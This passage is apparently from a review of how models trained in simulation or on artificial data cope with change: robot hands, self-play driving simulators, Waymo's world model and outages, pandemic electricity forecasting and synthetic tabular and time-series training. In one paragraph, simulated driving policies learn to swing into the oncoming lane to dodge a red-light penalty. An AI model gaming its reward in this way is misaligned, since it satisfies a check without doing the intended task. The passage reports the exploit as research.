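That agreement may weaken when a model is trained by reinforcement learning in the simulator. Jin and colleagues also took a model that had only imitated demonstrations and trained it further this way. Its success rate on the real robot rose from 5.6 to 33.4 per cent, and to 42.8 per cent when they randomised the simulator during that stage, the best result in the study. The model trained with randomisation succeeded in 70.8 per cent of simulated tests, 28 points more than on the robot, whereas the gap was 15 points for the best model that learned from demonstrations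 alone. The gap was largest for hitting a block with a hammer, with 72 per cent success in simulation and 16 per cent on the robot. A policy that learns by trial and error in a simulator may learn some of the simulator's faults along with the task, although the researchers also changed how the model outputs its movements, which could account for part of the difference.

An alternative to varying the simulator is to make it more realistic. Jin and colleagues found that better rendering of light and shadow helped up to a point, after which further realism added little. In *DISCOVERSE*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a simulator from laser scans and photographs of the real scenes where the robot would work. Across three tasks, robots trained in it without any real demonstrations succeeded about 11 per cent more often than those trained in the next best simulator. Randomly altering the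 training images raised the success rate by a further 29 to 31 per cent, depending on the learning method, so variation contributed more than the extra realism even in a close copy of the real scene. A simulator built from scans also goes out of date when the scene changes, like any other historical record.

### Adding real demonstrations

Engineers often have some real data, which they can combine with simulated data. Maddukuri, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim-and-Real Co-Training*, trained robots on both at once, minimising a weighted average of the two errors like the one Ben-David and colleagues studied. The weight matters because simulated demonstrations are much more numerous. If a team simply pooled 50 real demonstrations with 3,000 simulated ones, the real data would have less than 2 per cent of the influence. Weighting the two sources equally would raise that to 50 per cent.

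The researchers tested the method on a robot arm in a kitchen, with 50 human demonstrations for each task, and on a humanoid robot at a table, with 20. The simulated data came from a large existing collection of kitchen tasks, not designed for this purpose, and from "digital cousins", simulated scenes that resemble the real task without copying it exactly. Software turned a few dozen human demonstrations into thousands by cutting them into segments, shifting each segment to suit new object positions and rejoining them.

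Adding simulated data improved success on the real tasks by an average of 38 per cent over using the real demonstrations alone, even where the simulation differed noticeably from reality. The demonstrations are historical data, and robots trained only on them had some success, so simulation improved robots that were already useful. The researchers also report that varied simulated data helped the robots in real situations that the demonstrations had not covered.

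In a 2025 study of a robot that pushes objects across a table, Adam Wei and colleagues at MIT found that adding simulated data improved performance only up to a plateau, which rose when they added real data. They also found that errors in the simulated physics probably matter more than errors in appearance for tasks that depend on contact, whereas Jin and colleagues got more from realistic images than from realistic physics. The results may differ because of the tasks, since a robot that lifts a cup mainly needs to see where it is, while one that pushes an object has to predict how it will slide.

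The plateau is consistent with the bound of Ben-David and colleagues, because extra simulated cases reduce sampling error but not the mismatch between the simulator and the real world.

### Which conditions were really outside the range

An object is new to a robot trained in simulation if its effect on the robot's sensors and movements did not appear in the simulator. Reports of robots coping with the unknown are often based instead on whether the object itself appeared there. Several famous examples look less surprising when judged by effect.

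| Condition | Closest thing in training | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Cube hand: poked with a toy | random forces on the cube | kept working, no count of failures |
| Cube hand: rubber glove | varied friction and finger size | kept working, no count of failures |
| Cube hand: joint fails midway (simulated) | varied joint limits, no broken joints | more failures, partial recovery |
| ANYmal: mud and snow | rigid ground, varied shape and friction | kept walking |
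| ANYmal: snow misread as solid ground | maps corrupted at random | trusted its legs and kept walking |
| Swift: changed lighting | none | a weakness its designers acknowledged |
| Swift: crash | none | no recovery |

Robots coped best when training had produced similar effects from different causes, much as the cyclone models coped with strong Pacific storms after seeing strong storms in other oceans. When training contained nothing similar, the robots did badly or their designers did not expect them to cope. Mud and snow come closest to an exception, and the robot probably coped with them because it could infer the state of the ground from its recent movements.

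The most telling failure was unplanned. Before the cube project, OpenAI had trained a network to turn a block in the same hand, using randomisation ranges that the researchers set manually, and it had averaged 18.8 successes in a row. For the cube, they extended the rubber on the fingertips, enlarged a pulley in the wrist and rebuilt the cage that held the cameras. The old network averaged 4.0 on the modified hand. The researchers attribute the drop to changes in the equipment and the simulation since the first tests. The ranges had been wide enough to cover the original hand but were apparently too narrow for the modified one.

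Ordinary wear causes the same kind of change more slowly. Aljalbout and colleagues list fatigue, friction and temperature among the effects that simulators usually leave out, and all three alter how a robot responds to a command. A robot with a memory can adapt to such drift as long as the drift stays within the range covered in training. The automatic method widens that range without anyone having to guess which part will wear out, but only for the settings included in the simulator.

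## Self-driving cars trained in simulated traffic

A self-driving car has to anticipate other drivers, who push in, yield or brake partly because of what it does. Recorded traffic shows only how they responded to whoever was driving at the time. Developers do have large archives of recorded driving, and the simplest way to use them is to train a network to imitate the human drivers.

### How an imitator drifts off the record

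Imitation learning trains a network to predict what a human driver did next with the wheel and pedals from what she could observe, such as her speed, the lanes and the nearby cars. Training raises the probability that the network assigns to her actual choice. The network can closely match human drivers on recorded scenes it never trained on, but on the road its own actions affect what it sees next.

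A network that steers slightly too far to the right might leave the car 30 centimetres closer to the kerb than a human driver would. The recordings contain few examples of drivers recovering from that position, because good drivers seldom get there. The network's next action is therefore less reliable and may take the car further from the situations in the recordings, so the model itself causes a covariate shift.

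Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved in 2010 that the number of extra mistakes an imitator makes can grow with the square of the length of the task. For example, a network might make ten decisions a second, with a 1 in 10,000 chance at each one of slipping into unfamiliar conditions. If it always recovered at once, a one-minute drive of 600 decisions would contain 0.06 bad ones on average. If it never recovered, the average would be about 600² / (2 × 10,000) = 18. A car that sometimes recovers will do better than one that never does.

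More recordings help, because they include more of the unusual positions that drivers get into. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, tested an imitation model called SMART on nine-second scenes from a public Waymo dataset. When trained on 10 minutes of human driving, it caused a collision in 25 per cent of the test scenes. With 30 hours of driving the figure was 3.3 per cent, and with the whole training set of 52 days it was 1.6 per cent.

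Crashes and near-crashes are scarce even in an archive of 52 days of driving, which covers about 37,500 kilometres at an average of 30 kilometres an hour. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) cites a rate of one police-recorded crash per 829,000 kilometres for American drivers, and an estimate of one crash per 24,800 kilometres for San Francisco. The archive might therefore hold one or two crashes, or none.

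### Traffic made of copies

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues at Apple trained a driving network without human driving data. Their simulator, GIGAFLOW, fills a map with up to 150 road users, all controlled by the same network. The network learns by self-play, but its copies behave differently from one another.

The researchers made them differ mainly by changing what each one wants. Every road user earns a reward with nine parts:

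R = R_goal + R_collision + R_off-road + R_comfort + R_lane + R_velocity + R_reverse + R_stop-line + R_timestep

At the start of each run, the simulator draws most of the weights in these parts at random for each road user. In a collision, for example, a road user loses α + 0.1*v* points, where *v* is its speed in metres per second and α is between 0 and 3. At 10 metres per second, the most careful driver loses 4 points and the most reckless loses 1, the same number it gains by reaching a waypoint on its route. Other weights produce drivers who run red lights or, occasionally, drive against the traffic. The network receives the weights of the road user it is controlling but not those of the others, so it has to cope with other drivers without knowing what they are rewarded for.

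The simulator also varies each road user's size, from roughly a pedestrian to a large van, and how strongly its vehicle responds to the controls. Up to 5 per cent of road users sometimes fail to see other vehicles, and up to 10 per cent brake hard for no reason. Traffic lights change at random intervals, and in a fifth of runs they are all off. This is domain randomisation, as in robotics, applied to the motives and mistakes of other drivers as well.

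Most simulated driving is uneventful, so the network learns little from it. The training algorithm therefore estimates how much better or worse each action turned out than the network predicted, and discards the steps where the difference is very small, which make up about 80 per cent of the data. A full run covers 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. It costs roughly $8,000 at the reported price of about $5 per million kilometres.

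### Scores on unfamiliar benchmarks

The researchers then ran one trained driver, without further training, on three standard benchmarks. Each produces a score out of 100.

| Benchmark | Source of the scenes | What controls the other cars | Best rival | GIGAFLOW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, three sets of routes | invented towns | hand-written rules | 90, 92 and 83 | 93, 99 and 92 |
| nuPlan | recorded drives in four cities | a car-following formula | 92.2 | 93.8 |
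| Waymax | Waymo's recordings from several American cities | a car-following formula, along recorded paths | 94.3 | 99.2 |

All three tests were simulations, and no physical car took part. The paper's summary describes driving "amidst human drivers", but in nuPlan and Waymax the recordings supply only the starting scene and, in Waymax, the paths of the other cars. After that, each of those cars sets its speed by a formula:

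acceleration = a [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s*/s)²]

Here *v* is the car's speed, v₀ its desired speed, *s* the gap to the car in front and s* the desired gap. The formula produces orderly traffic, without the impatience or inattention of real drivers. The GIGAFLOW driver also received the positions of lanes and other vehicles as numbers, so it never had to interpret camera images. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues acknowledge both limits and make no claim about physical roads.

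The benchmarks differed in how unfamiliar they were to GIGAFLOW. It trained on distorted versions of CARLA's own maps, so the CARLA result is the weakest evidence of how it handles new places. The real street layouts in nuPlan and Waymax were new to it. nuPlan includes Singapore, where people drive on the left, but GIGAFLOW's training maps included mirror images, which also put traffic on the left. A better example of going beyond the training range is that the driver waited properly at red lights that lasted much longer than the ten-second maximum in training.

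Results from Waymax show imitation drift. A driver trained to copy humans was on average 2.3 metres from the recorded person's route, compared with 5.9 metres for the GIGAFLOW driver. But the imitator collided in 4.6 per cent of scenes, and the GIGAFLOW driver in 0.4 per cent. The comparison is inexact because the imitator's results come from an earlier paper, and the GIGAFLOW team fixed a fault in the simulated traffic before testing its own driver. That could explain some of the gap in collisions, but probably not most of it.

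The paper reports 3 million kilometres, or 17.5 years of driving, between incidents. This was in GIGAFLOW itself, where every other road user was a copy of the same network, set to drive cautiously. The researchers also removed the random errors in how vehicles responded to the controls. Human drivers share the road with people who drive differently from them, so the figure cannot be compared with the human crash rate.

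### Rules of the road that self-play does not supply

Simulated drivers trained only with copies of themselves can learn habits that work only among those copies. Physics doesn't determine which side of the road to drive on, and Cornelisse and colleagues, who include one of the GIGAFLOW researchers, point out that a network rewarded only for arriving safely might learn to drive in reverse or on the wrong side. In their tests, a driver trained by pure self-play with such a simple reward collided in 1.0 per cent of scenes among copies of itself and 2.7 per cent among replayed human drivers. *SPACeR* (2025), a paper on a similar method, calls this divergence from human behaviour a main obstacle to using self-play on real roads.

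GIGAFLOW avoided the problem by rewarding driving in lane and in the right direction. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues call this reward minimal, but Cornelisse and colleagues count nine separately tuned terms in it and consider the approach laborious and brittle.

An attempt to build on GIGAFLOW supports the second view. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained a similar driver on a map of Tartu, the Estonian city where they hope to use it. Of their two models, the one that got further along its routes scored 29, 17 and 23 on CARLA's three sets, against GIGAFLOW's 93, 99 and 92, and it sometimes stopped in the middle of tight turns. This is weak evidence against GIGAFLOW because the methods differed so much. The new network had about a tenth as many parameters and trained on 57 years of driving rather than 9,500. It had also not been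 trained on CARLA's maps.

The Tartu simulator marked a red light with a line across the lane entering a junction, and penalised cars that crossed it. Some cars learned to swing into the oncoming lane, pass around the end of the line and drive through the junction without penalty. This manoeuvre accounted for about 16 per cent of the 110 red-light violations the researchers inspected. Most of the others occurred because CARLA also penalises a car that has already crossed the line but not fully entered the junction when the light changes.

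The lack of a shared convention was clearest in how the cars handled right of way. Sisask and colleagues set up 63 encounters between a car on a main road and one on a side road with a give-way line. No cars collided, but the car on the main road yielded in 59 per cent of encounters. Hiding the line from the network changed the outcome of one encounter. The cars had learned to negotiate without learning the rule, which would be dangerous around human drivers who expect others to follow it.

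The Tartu team also randomised tyre friction, between 0.7 and 1.3. That range covers dry roads but not the wet and icy ones in the stopping-distance example. It was more useful to vary how strongly each car responded to steering and acceleration, which the network could not observe directly. Without this variation, the models made no meaningful progress in CARLA.

Cornelisse and colleagues found a cheaper source of convention in historical data. They first trained a small imitation model on human driving, then trained a second network by self-play with a penalty for departing from it:

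minimise over θ: L_self-play(θ) + λ E[ D(human model, policy) ]

D measures how far the two networks' action probabilities differ, and λ sets the weight on that difference. The average covers situations that the self-play driver reaches, so the imitation model influences the driver even where the car has drifted. The imitation model's predictions may be poor there, but the self-play reward still penalizes crashes.

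Adding 30 minutes of recorded human driving to simulation training cut the share of scenes with an at-fault collision from 2.1 to 0.7 per cent when the system drove among replayed human drivers. Using 30 hours of recordings instead brought no further fall. SMART, with 52 days of recordings, had a rate of 1.6 per cent. The system learned local customs from the recordings and practised recovering from mistakes in simulation, as neither source provided both.

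These tests were also simulated, and the recorded vehicles in them could not react to the car. A collision in 0.7 per cent of nine-second scenes is about one every 21 minutes, far too many for a real road. The human data and the test scenes came from the same Waymo collection, so the experiment does not show whether half an hour of human driving data from one country would help in another.

### Simulators learned from video

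GIGAFLOW represents a street as boxes and lines, which is fast but produces no camera images. A learned world simulator generates sensor readings such as camera images. It is a neural network that predicts the next images from recent ones and the car's next action, then repeats the process, much as FourCastNet forecasts the atmosphere step by step.

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, announced the Waymo World Model in February 2026. It builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind system trained on a very large and varied collection of videos. Waymo (2026) trained Genie 3 further to produce both camera images and readings from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. Engineers can control the simulated scene by changing how the car drives, rearranging the road and its users, or describing a scene in words. They can also turn an ordinary dashcam video into a scene as the car's sensors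 would record it. The published examples include a tornado, an elephant, a driver going the wrong way and a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture.

Starting with Genie 3 lets the simulator show events that Waymo's cars have never recorded. Most driving simulators learn only from their owner's recordings, a Waymo spokeswoman told TTNews, so they cannot show situations the owner's cars have never met. Many videos of floods and animals exist, even if no Waymo car filmed them. In the terms used for weather, this is translocation, because the simulator takes rare events from other places and cameras. It is still fitted to records, so it can be wrong about anything those videos don't reveal, such as how deep the water is or how lidar pulses scatter off a wall of spray. Nobody has a real lidar recording of a car meeting a tornado to check the simulation against.

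The announcement does not separate training from testing. It says the company's driving software masters situations in virtual worlds before it meets them on the road, and calls the simulations a more rigorous safety benchmark. Engineers can test the software by replaying a real encounter in a simulator to check whether the car could safely have gone ahead where it yielded. Such tests are useful even when the simulator is imperfect, as long as engineers confirm the failures it finds.

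Waymo gave no figures for how much the world model improved its cars, and no independent study appears to have measured it. The company claims a good overall record, with nearly 200 million miles driven without a human at the wheel. But that record mostly reflects ordinary days, and it can't be used to separate the effect of generated scenes from that of better sensors or more road data. A direct test would be to train two otherwise identical versions of the software, only one of them on generated floods, and drive both towards real water on a closed track.

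The closest thing to such a test was a storm in November 2026. Waymo paused its San Francisco service after several cars could not get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*. It is not public whether the software had ever trained on simulated floods, and stopping short of deep water may be the right decision. But the cars did not have a good way of dealing with flooded streets, nine months after Waymo showed that it could generate them in simulation.

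### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo cars stopped in the middle of streets with their hazard lights flashing, according to Mijares Torres (2025), in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*. At 5.46 p.m. Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's chief executive that one of its cars was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire. The San Francisco Chronicle obtained the messages, and Mass Transit (2026) reprinted its report. Waymo paused the service at 6 p.m. and resumed it a day later.

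Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published three days after the outage, gives the company's explanation. Its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns, but sometimes a car asks a remote worker to confirm its decision before crossing. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but a sudden spike in these requests created a backlog, and cars waiting for answers added to the congestion.

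A made-up example shows how quickly this can happen. If ten workers each need 30 seconds per request, they can answer 20 a minute. At 15 requests a minute, few cars wait long. At 25, the queue grows by five cars every minute, so after half an hour a car that asks for help joins 150 others and waits more than seven minutes. Waits keep growing until requests fall below 20 a minute. Stalled cars also hold up the traffic around them. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis, and suggested that treating each car as independent makes such blockages harder to clear.

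City records suggest the delays were widespread. Waymo cars stopped for two minutes or longer almost 1,600 times that day, and people had to remove about 60 by hand, according to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of a Fast Company magazine investigation. Waymo has not said how many requests its cars made or how long they waited.

So the immediate limit was the confirmation system, because the cars did cross dark junctions thousands of times. Their judgement was still involved, since a driver that has to ask for confirmation is not fully competent on its own. Waymo introduced the checks as a precaution early in its deployment and says they worked in smaller outages. The cars had therefore handled dark signals before, but not so many at once, and the assumption that only a few cars would need help at the same time failed for the first time.

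A car that stops when unsure behaves like the cautious forager in Lehman and colleagues' mushroom example. One car stopping does little harm, but many cars stopping at once on the same streets can block ambulances and fire engines. A car trained alone in a simulator would not learn this, however extreme the simulation. GIGAFLOW switched off all the traffic lights in a fifth of its runs, but its simulated drivers had no remote workers to wait for. To find the weakness, Waymo would have had to simulate its whole service, including the people answering the cars' requests, during a power cut across a third of the city.

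Waymo's main remedy was to send its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This resembles giving the braking car a sensor for friction. A car that knows about an outage can tell an expected dark signal from one that may be a local fault and deserve a second opinion. Waymo also promised to revise its emergency procedures and its training for emergency crews. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the American road safety regulator, said in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) that the government should require backup remote staff for catastrophic failures. Extra staff would also help in an earthquake, whereas information about power cuts would not.

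The next large disruption came in July 2026, when holiday gridlock in San Francisco held some Waymo cars so long that their batteries ran flat and they blocked traffic for hours (Trock, 2026, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*). A simulator like GIGAFLOW, whose runs last at most six minutes, could not reproduce a battery draining over an afternoon. According to GSMinfo, the mayor's office now considers the cars reliable in normal conditions but prone to fail in unusual ones, and keeps them away from large events.

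## Demand forecasts in the pandemic and a predictor trained on simulated drift

Power companies can store very little electricity, so they forecast demand and schedule production to match it. Their models learn from several years of records how consumption depends on the hour, the weekday, the season and the temperature. When governments closed businesses and told people to stay at home in the spring of 2020, demand suddenly differed from what it had been on the same weekday in the same weather. This regime change had a known date, and grid operators measured its effects every hour.

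### A French model before and after 16 March 2020

Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020), in *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*, studied the kind of model that their employer, the electricity company EDF, relies on most. It adds up separate effects:

demand = baseline + weekday + season + temperature + recent demand + noise

Each effect is a number or a curve fitted to past data. "Recent demand" means demand a day and a week earlier. The researchers fitted a separate model for each half-hour of the day, using records from January 2012 to August 2019.

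Until 15 March 2020 the forecasts had an average error of 1.39 per cent. In the following month the average error rose to 4.83 per cent because the model kept overestimating demand. EDF's experts had to correct its output. The researchers used observed temperatures rather than weather forecasts, so errors in daily operation would have been somewhat larger in every period.

An error of nearly 5 per cent is expensive for a grid operator, but the EDF model was still of some use during lockdown. Its error was not much higher than the 4.10 per cent that a simple statistical model without weather data had before the pandemic.

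### Updating the model every day

Obst and colleagues kept the shape of each fitted curve and let only its size change as new data arrived. They updated the sizes with a Kalman filter, a method from 1960 that corrects an estimate after every observation:

new θ = old θ + K × (actual demand − forecast)

K sets how much of each error the filter treats as a lasting change. In the simplest case, where θ is just the overall level of demand,

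K = P / (P + σ²)

P is the filter's uncertainty about θ, and σ² is the size of the random day-to-day noise. Each observation reduces P, and each day the filter adds a small amount, Q, to P to allow for real change in θ.

Suppose a lockdown cuts demand by 10 per cent. A filter tuned to calm years might have K = 0.05, so it closes a twentieth of the remaining gap each day and its forecast is still about 7 per cent too high after a week. With K = 0.5, the gap after a week is below 0.1 per cent. But the fast filter also reacts more to noise, so its errors on ordinary days are about 15 per cent larger than those of a forecaster who knew the true level, compared with about 1 per cent larger for the slow filter.

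A third option is to adjust the filter when conditions are known to have changed, as the researchers did by making Q very large once, at the start of the lockdown. If this raises P to σ² in the example, K is 1/2 after the first day, then 1/3, then 1/4, and the gap after a week is about 1.3 per cent. K continues to fall, so noise affects the estimate less as the new regime settles.

The table shows average errors for France.

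| Forecast | 1 Sept 2019 to 15 March 2020 | 16 March to 15 April | 16 April to 7 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model left as fitted | 1.39% | 4.83% | 3.12% |
| Updated daily, tuned to earlier years | 1.26% | 3.66% | 1.89% |
| Updated daily and told of the break | – | 2.73% | 1.62% |
| Model adjusted with Italian data only | – | 4.11% | 6.09% |
| Every day treated as a Saturday | 8.33% | 6.09% | 8.40% |
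| Weighted mixture of twelve forecasts | 1.28% | 2.54% | 1.49% |

By late spring the updated models were nearly as accurate as the original had been before the pandemic. Some of the improvement came from demand settling down, since the original model also improved without updates. But the updated models had about half its error, and they were trained without a simulator or an adversary. This is direct evidence against the claim that models trained on historical data need simulation to cope with change.

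### The cost of waiting for new data

A model that adapts online cannot learn a new regime until that regime has produced data. On 16 and 17 March, the unadapted model had a typical error of 3,005 megawatts (MW). The filter given information about the break did only a little better, at 2,674 MW.

The researchers reduced the early errors by using data from Italy, which had locked down a week before France. They measured how the Italian data changed the coefficients of an Italian model, scaled those changes to the size of French demand, and applied them to the French model. This cut the error on the first two days to 1,984 MW, a third less than the unadjusted model's. But Italian demand then recovered faster than French demand, and in the second period the adjusted model's error was nearly twice the unadjusted model's. The adjustment worked as a temporary substitute until French data arrived.

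Consumption on every day of the lockdown came to resemble a Saturday's, so they also used a model that treated every day as a Saturday. It forecast poorly on its own because it predicted too little demand, but the other models predicted too much, and adding it to the mixture cut the error in the first month from 3.01 to 2.54 per cent. *Improving Load Forecast in Energy Markets During COVID-19* (2021) applies the same idea to training, using weekends from before the stay-at-home orders as extra examples, and reports better forecasts when the pandemic began.

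Both methods resemble the translocation seen in weather models, except that a person had to choose the comparison. Someone who knows that offices will close can guess that demand on Tuesday will look like demand on a Saturday, but a model fitted to weekdays and temperatures cannot predict this.

An electricity forecaster learns the true demand within a day or so, but a bank may wait years to find out whether a borrower repays, and by then the economy may have changed again. Online adaptation also helps little when the first mistake is fatal, as when a self-driving car detects ice too late to stop.

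### A contest after the break

The French study looked back at data its researchers already had. A live contest is a stronger test because nobody can tune a method to the answers. The IEEE DataPort competition on forecasting demand after the onset of COVID-19 was such a contest. *Forecasting time series with constraints* (2025) uses it as a benchmark and cites Farrokhabadi and colleagues for it.

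From 18 January to 16 February 2021, entrants forecast hourly electricity demand at an undisclosed location with an average load of 1.1 gigawatts, roughly that of a million people. They had records from March 2017 onwards and predicted each hour's demand 16 to 40 hours ahead. After each forecast, the organisers released another day of data. The rules banned outside data, so entrants could not use data from other countries or look up local lockdown rules.

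De Vilmarest and Goude (2021) describe their winning entry in *State-Space Models Win the IEEE DataPort Competition*. They fitted several kinds of model to pre-2020 data, then updated them with Kalman filters. The table gives average errors in MW over the contest period.

| Model | Left as fitted | Updated, with equal weight on all days since March 2020 | Updated quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent demand only | 14.6 | 27.9 | 14.3 |
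| Linear, with weather and calendar | 22.8 | 14.4 | 11.2 |
| Additive, like EDF's | 22.7 | 28.4 | 12.4 |
| Small neural network | 16.7 | 35.4 | 12.4 |

Every model in the table adapts slightly, through a small correction based on its latest errors. That correction alone cut the neural network's error by 57 per cent, so a completely frozen network's error would have been far higher than 16.7 MW.

In the contest, resetting the filter once (middle column) made three of the four models worse than leaving them alone. The same method had worked well in France, where the test ended less than three months after the lockdown began. The likely reason is that a filter of this type averages everything since the reset, so by January 2021 it barely responded to new data, and much of what it had averaged came from conditions that no longer held.

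The winning entry weighted many forecasts by their recent accuracy and had an average error of 10.84 MW, about 1 per cent of average demand. *Smoothed Bernstein Online Aggregation for Day-Ahead Electricity Demand Forecasting* (2021) describes the third-placed entry, which also combined many models and updated their weights as results came in. The winners, De Vilmarest and Goude, found afterwards that their error would have been 10.51 MW if they had not kept changing their method by hand during the contest. They had overreacted to a few good days from one model or another.

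The contest covered one place for one month, ten months after the break. Its results show that adaptation can work well once data from the new regime are available, but it did not test forecasts for the first days of a lockdown.

### Learning from millions of artificial tables

A Kalman filter corrects a model after its forecasts have failed. In *Drift-Resilient TabPFN*, Helli, Schnurr and colleagues (2024) instead tried to train a network in simulation to recognise how relationships between variables are changing and project the change forward. The network makes predictions from tables, such as a list of patients with their test results and diagnoses.

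It builds on an earlier network called TabPFN, which was trained on artificial tables to learn in context. Most methods fit new parameters to each table, but TabPFN takes the whole table as input, including both the rows with known answers and the rows to predict.

To make one artificial table, the computer draws a random causal model, with random weights and functions for its links and noise in each variable. It then picks a few links to change over time. A second random causal model takes the date as input and outputs the change in each of those links. Because the second model controls all the changes, several links often drift together, as they might when a new hospital policy affects many measurements at once.

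The computer then generates rows for a series of periods. It randomly picks some variables as the visible columns and another as the answer, and hides the rest. Depending on where the changing links are, the table may show covariate shift, label shift, regime change or a mixture.

The network then receives the table with answers for some periods and has to predict the answers for others. Training adjusts its parameters to solve:

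minimise over θ: E_D∼ρ [ −log q(y | x, t, D_known, θ) ]

D is an artificial table, ρ is the random process that draws the tables, and D_known is the part of D with answers. For a row *x* from period *t*, *q* is the probability the network assigns to the true answer *y*. The loss is small when *q* is close to 1.

This method applies domain randomisation to tables, and the labelled rows serve the same purpose as the robot hand's memory. Training used about 30.7 million artificial tables and took about a week on eight graphics processors. The researchers then used the network on every test table without retraining it.

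Suppose the weight of salary in predicting whether people repay loans was 0.8 in 2021, 0.7 in 2022 and 0.6 in 2023. A model fitted to all three years would use about 0.7 for 2024, and one fitted only to the latest year would use 0.6. A network trained on many tables with steady drift might use 0.5. This approach relies on the drift continuing in the same way.

### Large gains on artificial tests, small ones on real data

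Helli and colleagues tested the network on eight artificial and ten real data sets. They split each at a random date and scored predictions for later periods, without giving any method the answers for those periods. The other methods tested included ordinary TabPFN, three widely used decision-tree methods (CatBoost, XGBoost and LightGBM), and several neural networks trained in ways intended to resist shifts over time. These methods could use all the past data, with or without the dates, and most could also train on the latest period alone.

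| Measure, on later periods | Artificial data: best rival | Artificial data: Drift-Resilient TabPFN | Real data: best rival | Real data: Drift-Resilient TabPFN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 66.5% | 75.4% | 71.2% | 73.6% |
| Ranking score (ROC AUC) | 0.749 | 0.844 | 0.820 | 0.822 |
| Calibration error (lower is better) | 0.164 | 0.126 | 0.083 | 0.062 |

The ranking score is roughly the chance that a model rates a case that belongs to a class above one that doesn't. On real data, the gain in this score is far smaller than its margin of error. Accuracy improved by about one correct answer in every 42. The calibration result is more useful because the network's predicted probabilities were closer to the actual frequencies when conditions had changed.

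Ordinary TabPFN is the most informative comparison, because it trained on the same number of artificial tables without simulated drift. It had the highest ranking score of the competing models on the real data, 0.820, and simulating drift added almost nothing to that score. On new rows from the same periods as the training data, the network trained on drift was also slightly less accurate, with 81.4 per cent against 82.2 per cent on the real datasets.

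The artificial tests may overstate how well the method works, because their steady motion suits a network trained to project trends. In one test, two crescent-shaped groups of points rotate by 18 degrees in each period. In another, a small circle slides around the inside of a larger one. The researchers attribute the weaker gains on real data partly to smaller shifts and partly to changes that are more complex and harder to project.

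One of the neural-network methods is relevant to the adversarial half of the claim. It trained on whichever time periods currently had the worst error, and averaged 58.0 per cent accuracy across all 18 data sets, against 62.7 per cent for the same kind of network trained in the ordinary way. This doesn't discredit worst-case training in general, since neural networks did poorly on these small tables however they were trained.

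Two of the ten real data sets do not follow a change over time. One sorts heart patients by age, and the other sorts houses in Ames, Iowa, by when they were built. Three others use Maryland census records from 2015 to 2021, which include the pandemic, but the reported scores are averages over all ten sets and do not show performance during the pandemic separately.

The method is also limited to small tables, because its computation grows with the square of the number of rows. The test sets had between about 300 and 2,200 rows, and the researchers had to cut an Australian electricity data set of 45,312 rows to a small sample. A bank with millions of loans could not use the method directly.

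Abrupt change is harder to predict. If a relationship is stable until February and breaks in March, a table that ends in February contains no sign of the break, and training on simulated drift cannot reveal it. Good calibration could at least make the network less confident about the distant future. Once the table includes some labelled rows from March, the network can use them without retraining, but this is online adaptation and requires the same wait for data.

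### Forecasters trained on artificial series

Since 2024, the use of artificial data has spread to time-series foundation models. These models train on a very large number of series and then forecast a new one from its recent history alone. Developers use artificial series because public real ones are scarce compared with text, and artificial series are now a core component of leading models, according to *Distillation of Synthetic Data for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026).

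The artificial series vary in realism. ForecastPFN, an early example, built its series by combining a seasonal pattern, a trend and noise in a fixed formula. *Synthetic Series-Symbol Data Generation for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) criticises that approach as too narrow and generates series from randomly drawn formulas instead. TempoPFN uses many kinds of generator, including random processes and methods for synthesising sound. Moroshan, Siems and colleagues (2025) report that on three public benchmarks it beat most models trained on real data, although it had never trained on a real series.

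Other results are less favourable. *Zero-shot Forecasting by Simulation Alone* (2026) says that artificial data could not yet fully replace real data, and tries to close the gap for industrial series with trends, seasons and irregular spikes. *SynForecast* (Sprangers, Challu and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which adding artificial series to a full set of real ones increased the error in 67 per cent of trials.

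Sprangers and colleagues, who work at the forecasting company Nixtla, also ran their own tests on real series from the M4 forecasting competition. They compared a small neural network trained only on artificial series with the same network trained on the real series to be forecast. When each daily, monthly or quarterly series had only 16 to 36 past observations, training on artificial series cut the error by 26 to 34 per cent. With the full history, it raised the error by 7 to 17 per cent on all but hourly data.

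On the hourly series, with the full history, the network trained on artificial series had 4.6 times the error of the one trained on real data. The researchers traced this to the lack of a daily cycle in the artificial series. Adding one cut the error by 43 to 63 per cent in the two types of model they tested.

Traditional methods still had the lowest error in nine of ten comparisons. In seven of them, the best method was an automatic version of exponential smoothing. Like the Kalman filter, it adapts by updating its estimates after every observation, in this case estimates of level, trend and season. The learned models were small and untuned, so larger ones might do better.

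These scores don't show how well the models handle abrupt breaks, because an average over thousands of series can hide poor forecasts for the few that break. Some developers include breaks in training. Google, for example, trains TimesFM partly on artificial series with sudden steps. Nixtla's software can add a sudden change of level, trend or variance to a series while leaving everything else identical, so researchers can measure how the break alone affects forecast error. The electricity contest would be a good test on real data. Researchers could give a forecaster trained on artificial series the same records one day at a time and compare its error with the winners' 10.84 MW.

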